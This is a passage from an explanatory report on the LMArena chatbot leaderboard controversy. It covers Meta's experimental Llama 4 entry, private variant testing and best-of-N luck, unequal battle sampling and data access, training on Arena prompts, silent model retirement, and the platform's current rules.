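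LeCun goes further than Meta by describing the choice of models as a way to improve the published results rather than as ordinary experimenting. He was leaving on bad terms and criticised his new boss in the same interview, so he had reasons to be harsh. But his central claim matches Meta's own small print from April 2025, at least for the Arena, where the score came from a model other than the one released. In the quoted remarks, he does not say that anyone trained Llama 4 on test questions, the accusation Al-Dahle had denied.

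### Were the voters wrong?

A Beebom reporter read through the published battles and, in *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, called it baffling that users kept preferring answers that were overlong and often incorrect. This is one person's impression, and the article includes no count of the errors in either model's answers. The voters may have missed the mistakes, or the other answers may have contained mistakes too.

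Voters really did like the experimental version, and they still did after the launch. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) includes an example Bradley–Terry ranking in which it is seventh, one place above Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the list includes models released months later. The voting was blind, so Meta's name and publicity can't explain the result.

Second place may even have been a fair description for someone who wanted a lively chat partner. The ranking misled people because they could not get the model it described. A developer who chose Maverick for its score of 1417 would have downloaded a model that voters liked much less. *The Llama 4 Herd*, a technical survey from 2026, advises readers to check that the model on a leaderboard is exactly the one released. It relies instead on Meta's published test results for the released version, which avoids the mismatch but means trusting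 the developer's own tests.

Votes on short conversations also don't show whether people would keep liking the experimental version. A style that is charming at first may become tiresome with repeated use. Meta may have seen how people responded over longer periods, but it has not published such a comparison.

It is also hard to say how common this kind of tuning was. The Decoder thought other developers were probably optimising for the Arena in similar ways, but gave no examples. Outsiders could measure the effect with Maverick because Meta had labelled its entry and released a second version for comparison. They have no such comparison when a company tunes its only public version to please voters.

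## Did private testing and unequal access distort the ranking?

Meta could choose its Llama 4 entry from many candidates because the Arena let developers test unreleased models privately. Later in April 2025, Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing favoured a few large developers, which also got more battles and data than everyone else. They presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later that year.

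Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, quotes their account of how the study began. A Cohere model seemed to appear in fewer battles than closed models. When the researchers asked the Arena why, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants. Cohere had a stake in the findings, but its models also gave the researchers data that most outsiders lack.

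Their largest dataset covers about two million battles from April 2023 to August 2024. Most entries include only the two models, the result, and labels for language and subject, without the conversation. The dataset also seems to leave out private variants, so the researchers themselves collected another 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025.

### How many variants did developers test?

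Singh and colleagues asked the chatbots in the battles they collected to identify themselves. The Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ranking. The researchers identified 64 private models from ten developers and found 14 more that they could not attribute to a developer. Meta had 27, Google had ten and Amazon had seven. Meta had 16 more on the separate leaderboard for models that read images. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories.

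The count of 27 could be slightly off because chatbots can be wrong about who made them. Some of the Arena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers attributed them correctly because they recognised the aliases. The company did not dispute the count in its reply to the paper.

LMArena rejected the charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large laboratories tested more because they made more models. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

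The policy on private testing was public, but LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests that the old wording had left this unclear. Allowing every developer to do so also helps some more than others, because a small laboratory may have only one variant to test.

In its first response, which Willison quotes, the company said it only published the score of the model a developer released. Willison objected that this missed the main point, because a developer could see the scores of all its variants before choosing which to release, and the public would never see the others.

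### How much does picking the best add?

Suppose a developer tests ten identical copies of a model. Each copy gets different users, prompts and opponents, so the scores will differ by chance. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the ten will be about 15 points too high on average.

The calculation has two parts:

expected luck = (expected highest of N random draws) × (standard error)

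The highest of ten draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 averages 1.54. If ten copies of a model each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will therefore be, on average, 15.4 points above the model's true score by luck alone.

If the models are evenly matched and there are no ties, the standard error is about 347/√n points after n votes. The table shows the expected gain from luck for different numbers of identical variants. The first column of results uses the minimum number of votes a model currently needs to get a score, and the second uses the number in LMArena's example.

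| Variants tested | Luck after 1,000 votes each (points) | Luck after 3,000 votes each (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Each additional variant tested adds less to the score gained by luck. Testing 50 variants instead of 10 raises that gain by less than half, while tripling the votes cuts it by about two-fifths.

The first version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* included a plot in which private testing raised the best score by about 100 points. LMArena objected that the plot was a simulation unrelated to the Arena's data. The researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve centred on 1,200, and the size of the gain depended on the width they chose for the curve. In LMArena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

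The objection was fair, and Singh and colleagues changed the simulation. The revised version generates battles and estimates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, and in it, testing 20 variants adds about 50 points. But a summary box in the revised paper still lists a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants.

For identical variants, the two sides' estimates are much closer than those numbers suggest. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of about 18 points from luck. Their approximation, √(2 ln N), overstates the expected maximum, and the exact value gives the 14 points in the table. If three battles in ten were ties and each counted as half a win, the gain would fall to about 12 points, almost the same as LMArena's 11.

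An outside estimate also supports a figure of this size for well-tested models. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) resampled 4,676 public Arena battles to estimate how much a developer would gain by reporting the best of 27 scores. The gain was 45 points with a median of 163 votes per model. The projected gain fell to 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median for a model at launch. Messing formerly worked at Meta and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind, but the larger number of votes explains most of the drop, because 21 times as many votes reduces the standard error by a factor of about 4.6.

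Ten points can still change a headline, because the top models' scores are so close that a lucky score at launch could move a model up several places.

### Luck fades, but a better fit to voters' taste does not

Real variants are rarely identical. One may write longer answers, another sound more cheerful, and a third be better at mathematics. The developer then gains from real differences in how much voters like the variants, as well as from luck.

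Suppose ten variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points. The highest measured score will average about 34 points (1.54 × 22.4) above that of the typical variant. Real differences make up 80% (400/500) of the variance, so about 27 of those 34 points are a true advantage with voters and the other 7 are luck.

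New votes reduce only the 7 points that came from luck. If the site keeps the original votes and collects the same number again, those points shrink by half. Today's text ranking has about 43,000 appearances per model, enough to shrink even 14 points of luck from the first 3,000 votes to about one. The 27-point advantage would remain for as long as voters' tastes stayed the same.

This distinction explains most of the disagreement about the simulation. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the company argued that the researchers had confused luck with differences between variants. It called the differences "not a problem", because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers select the best model. The revised simulation still includes these differences, and Singh and colleagues argue that identical variants would be less realistic.

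Both positions are reasonable. If a developer finds a variant that explains things more clearly, releasing it helps users and the higher score is deserved. But Arena voters also reward length, formatting and some kinds of tone. If all ten variants in the example were equally useful and differed only in style, the developer would still gain the 27 points. Style control would remove part of that gain, but only for the features it measures.

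LMArena's claim that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements" is too strong, because a change of style alone could produce such a gain.

Selection also affects comparisons between developers. Suppose two companies make equally good models, but one tests ten variants on the Arena and the other tests one. The first company's model will probably rank higher, partly because its developers had more chances to learn what the voters liked. The second company could use other tests to choose among its variants, but those would reflect Arena voters' preferences less closely.

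### What happened when Cohere submitted several variants?

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the Arena they were the same. They then compared two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests.

| Pair | Higher score | Lower score | Gap | Models ranked between them |
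|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies, 8B | 1,069 (+19/−23) | 1,052 (+21/−22) | 17 | 4 |
| Different variants, 32B | 1,097 (+29/−25) | 1,059 (+18/−23) | 38 | 9 |

LMArena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that the researchers had omitted them although the company had supplied them. The revised paper includes the margins. The company was right that the 17-point gap does not indicate a real difference. If these are 95% margins, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two copies of the same model would typically differ by about 12 points.

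This does not defeat the researchers' argument, though, because they knew the copies were identical and wanted to show that chance alone could put four other models between them. A developer that published only the higher score from two such copies would gain an average of 6 points by chance.

The gap between the different variants is harder to attribute to luck. It is about 2.2 times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one pair out of 36. One of the variants probably did suit voters better, but we cannot estimate from a single pair how much other developers gain from choosing among variants. The researchers also did not examine which features of the better variant's answers helped it.

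### Did large developers get more battles?

The second complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is about sampling, or how often the site picks a model for a battle. Singh and colleagues found the largest share of a single day's battles that any one model from each developer received. That share was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small company.

These peaks come from samples of about 100 to 200 battles a day. OpenAI's peak is 34 battles out of 100, on the day after the date in the name of its GPT-4.5 preview. Comparing peaks also favors developers with more models, because they have more chances of an unusually high day. The peaks therefore give a poor idea of the usual difference between companies.

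LMArena said that it sampled the best models more often, regardless of developer, to give users a better experience. That could explain some of the difference, but Google's peak sampling rate came from an unreleased model with the alias "enigma", which appeared in 52 of 152 battles. The site also gave new models extra battles, and each private variant counted as new.

The Arena adjusts its calculation for uneven sampling, so extra battles make a model's score more precise but do not by themselves raise its expected value. The stronger concern is that each battle also gives the developer a prompt from a real user.

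### Who received the data?

A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt the Arena sends to that model. If another company hosted the model, the developer had to rely on public releases or ask the Arena for up to 20% of the model's battles. More variants also bring in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

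Singh and colleagues estimated that the two developers with the most data had received 20.4% and 19.2% of all Arena data. The first version of the paper named them as OpenAI and Google, respectively. Together, 83 open-weight models with licences that restrict their use had received 29.7%. The estimates are based on how many battles each developer's models took part in, so they measure the data a company could have collected, not what it used for training.

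LMArena said the paper put open models' share at only 8.8%, when the correct figure was 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions. The 8.8% covered only models with fully open-source licences, while LMArena also counted open-weight models such as Llama. Adding the paper's open-source and open-weight groups gives 38.5%, which is close to LMArena's figure if both refer to battles. In their conference slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues put proprietary developers' share at 61.4%, which is consistent with the 38.5%.

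The two sides largely agree on how the data were divided between open and closed models, but disagree about whether the division was unfair. Favouring the leading models serves users if they mainly want to try those models, but it also gives the companies that are already ahead more information about what Arena users ask.

### Can a developer train for the Arena?

Old prompts are useful to a developer if people keep asking similar things. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, removing duplicates within a month reduced the number of prompts by a fifth. Prompts were repeated less across months. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

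Most prompts were therefore new, so a developer could not do well just by memorising answers. It could still learn which subjects and kinds of answer to prepare for. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's usual mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

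The researchers then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

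The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, an increase of 26 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 112% gain. General knowledge did not improve. This is good evidence that training on Arena conversations can improve a model's answers to similar prompts, at least as rated by an AI judge.

The experiment does not show whether Arena conversations taught the model to reason better about difficult requests or only to write in a style that GPT-4o prefers. It also did not include a comparison with the same amount of ordinary chat data from another site. Any realistic conversations might have produced part of the gain, and access to the Arena would then matter less.

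LMArena objected that results on ArenaHard, which has fixed questions and no human votes, didn't support the paper's claim about the Arena. The researchers had relied on ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with the Arena ranking. But a test can rank existing models almost as human voters do and still overrate a model trained to do well on it.

Singh and colleagues partly accepted the correction. The original abstract described gains of up to 112% "on the arena distribution", while the conference abstract gives ArenaHard as the test and omits the names of Meta, Google and OpenAI. The main claims remain, and their slides still include the finding that data access allows overfitting, meaning that a model improves on one test without becoming better in general.

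### Models that quietly stopped appearing

The fourth complaint is that the Arena retired models without saying so. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles in March and April 2025, while the Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. The site still showed the other models' scores, but hardly any new votes came in to update them.

By this measure, the Arena had retired 87.8% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. The gap between open and proprietary models was modest, and most older models of every kind had disappeared. The Arena may also have retired some open models because they were weaker or had newer replacements.

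Retiring a model can affect the ranking because users' questions change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If a model that is excellent in Russian leaves the site before many Russian speakers arrive, its score will come mainly from English battles, while newer models' scores will reflect more of their Russian answers. The Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot a single strength, so it does not adjust for this difference in languages.

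The researchers simulated the retirement of models, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B usually beat model D on the first task and lost to it on the second. When D was retired before the second task became common, D and another model ranked lower than they should have. A second simulation showed that scores also become unreliable if retirements leave groups of models with too few opponents in common.

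Both simulations show how the ranking could go wrong, but not how wrong the real ranking was. The researchers chose the win rates in the first simulation and restricted the pairings in the second. The Arena has hundreds of models and many links between them, so its errors could be much smaller than the simulated ones. One test would be to return a sample of retired models to battles and check whether their scores change.

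LMArena conceded that it needed to be more open about retiring models. It promised to explain the process more clearly and to mark the models it had retired. Its mid-2025 policy set 15 June 2025 as the starting date for a public list.

### What the rules allow now

The public list of retired models still exists, and Arena directs readers of its changelog to GitHub, a code-sharing site, for updates. Under the rules in force in late October 2026, Arena may still retire models for a broad range of reasons, such as when a newer model in the same series exists or when several developers offer cheaper and strictly better models. Singh and colleagues had proposed instead retiring the weakest 30% within each licence group, which would keep strong open models on the site.

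The current rules explicitly allow developers to test several variants privately if the site has capacity. Arena tests each variant until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it, and the results stay private, as before. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. The rules don't limit the number of variants or require disclosure of how many a developer tried. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit and disclosure, and for a ban on withdrawing scores.

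Private variants can also take up a large part of the site's traffic. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model. Arena usually gives the public models in these battles an equal chance of appearing, but it can adjust the rates to protect the leaderboard or improve users' experience.

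The main safeguard against a lucky score is the preliminary label. In 2025, LMArena proposed to use it only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The present rule has no ten-model threshold, which is an improvement, but it requires only "enough" new votes before Arena removes the label. The rules also don't require Arena to drop votes cast before the release. If Arena keeps them, some of the luck will stay in the score after it removes the label.

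Counting only votes from after the release would remove that luck completely. Arena can already calculate scores this way. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it did not link the change to private testing.

Arena's rules on access to data have become less specific. Under the mid-2025 policy, a developer received a sample of at most 20% of the votes after a private test. The October rules give no such figure. Arena now promises to share conversation data with developers "to help them improve their models", after removing identifying details. The rules also omit the earlier promise to publish every vote behind the leaderboard and refer instead to releasing "a fraction" of the data.

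### Has anyone audited the ranking since?

Nobody outside the company seems to have counted private variants since March 2025. The closest thing to a later audit is a statistical check in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, where Yang and Chen (2026) asked how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing.

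The answer depends on how much the variants tend to get lucky or unlucky together. On a test with fixed questions, two closely related models tend to get the same questions right, so testing the second adds less chance of a lucky result. On the Arena, each variant meets different users and prompts. When Yang and Chen resampled the battles in the 140k set, the chance variations in the scores of models from the same developer were almost unrelated. Each additional private variant therefore gives a developer nearly a full extra chance of a high score.

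They then measured the gaps between neighbouring models near the top of the ranking. In an ordinary one-sided test, a lead has to exceed about 1.6 standard errors to count as convincing. If the leader was the best of 27 independent variants, a simple correction raises the threshold to about 2.9.

Most of the gaps were between 0.04 and 1.4 standard errors, too small to be convincing even without private testing. The first-place model led the second by 2.47 standard errors, which passed the ordinary test but failed after allowing for 27 variants. In any case, both models came from the same developer. Another gap near the top was 3.9 standard errors and passed both tests. The experimental Llama 4 entry was in the top ten, but its margin was only one standard error.

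When a model fails the test, the votes are not enough to rule out luck, but the model may still deserve its rank. Yang and Chen also had no records of real private tests, so they used 27, the only documented count. They did not reproduce the Arena's full calculation, so their check is only an illustration and cannot settle whether the official ranking is right.

They recommend that leaderboards publish the number of candidates and a record of how the developer fixed the list of candidates before seeing any results. The number alone would not be enough, because their correction does not cover cases where a developer uses the first scores to design the next variants. In 2025, Willison had asked for a simpler disclosure in the form of a footnote beside the top model with the number of variants tested and all their scores. The October 2026 rules require neither disclosure.
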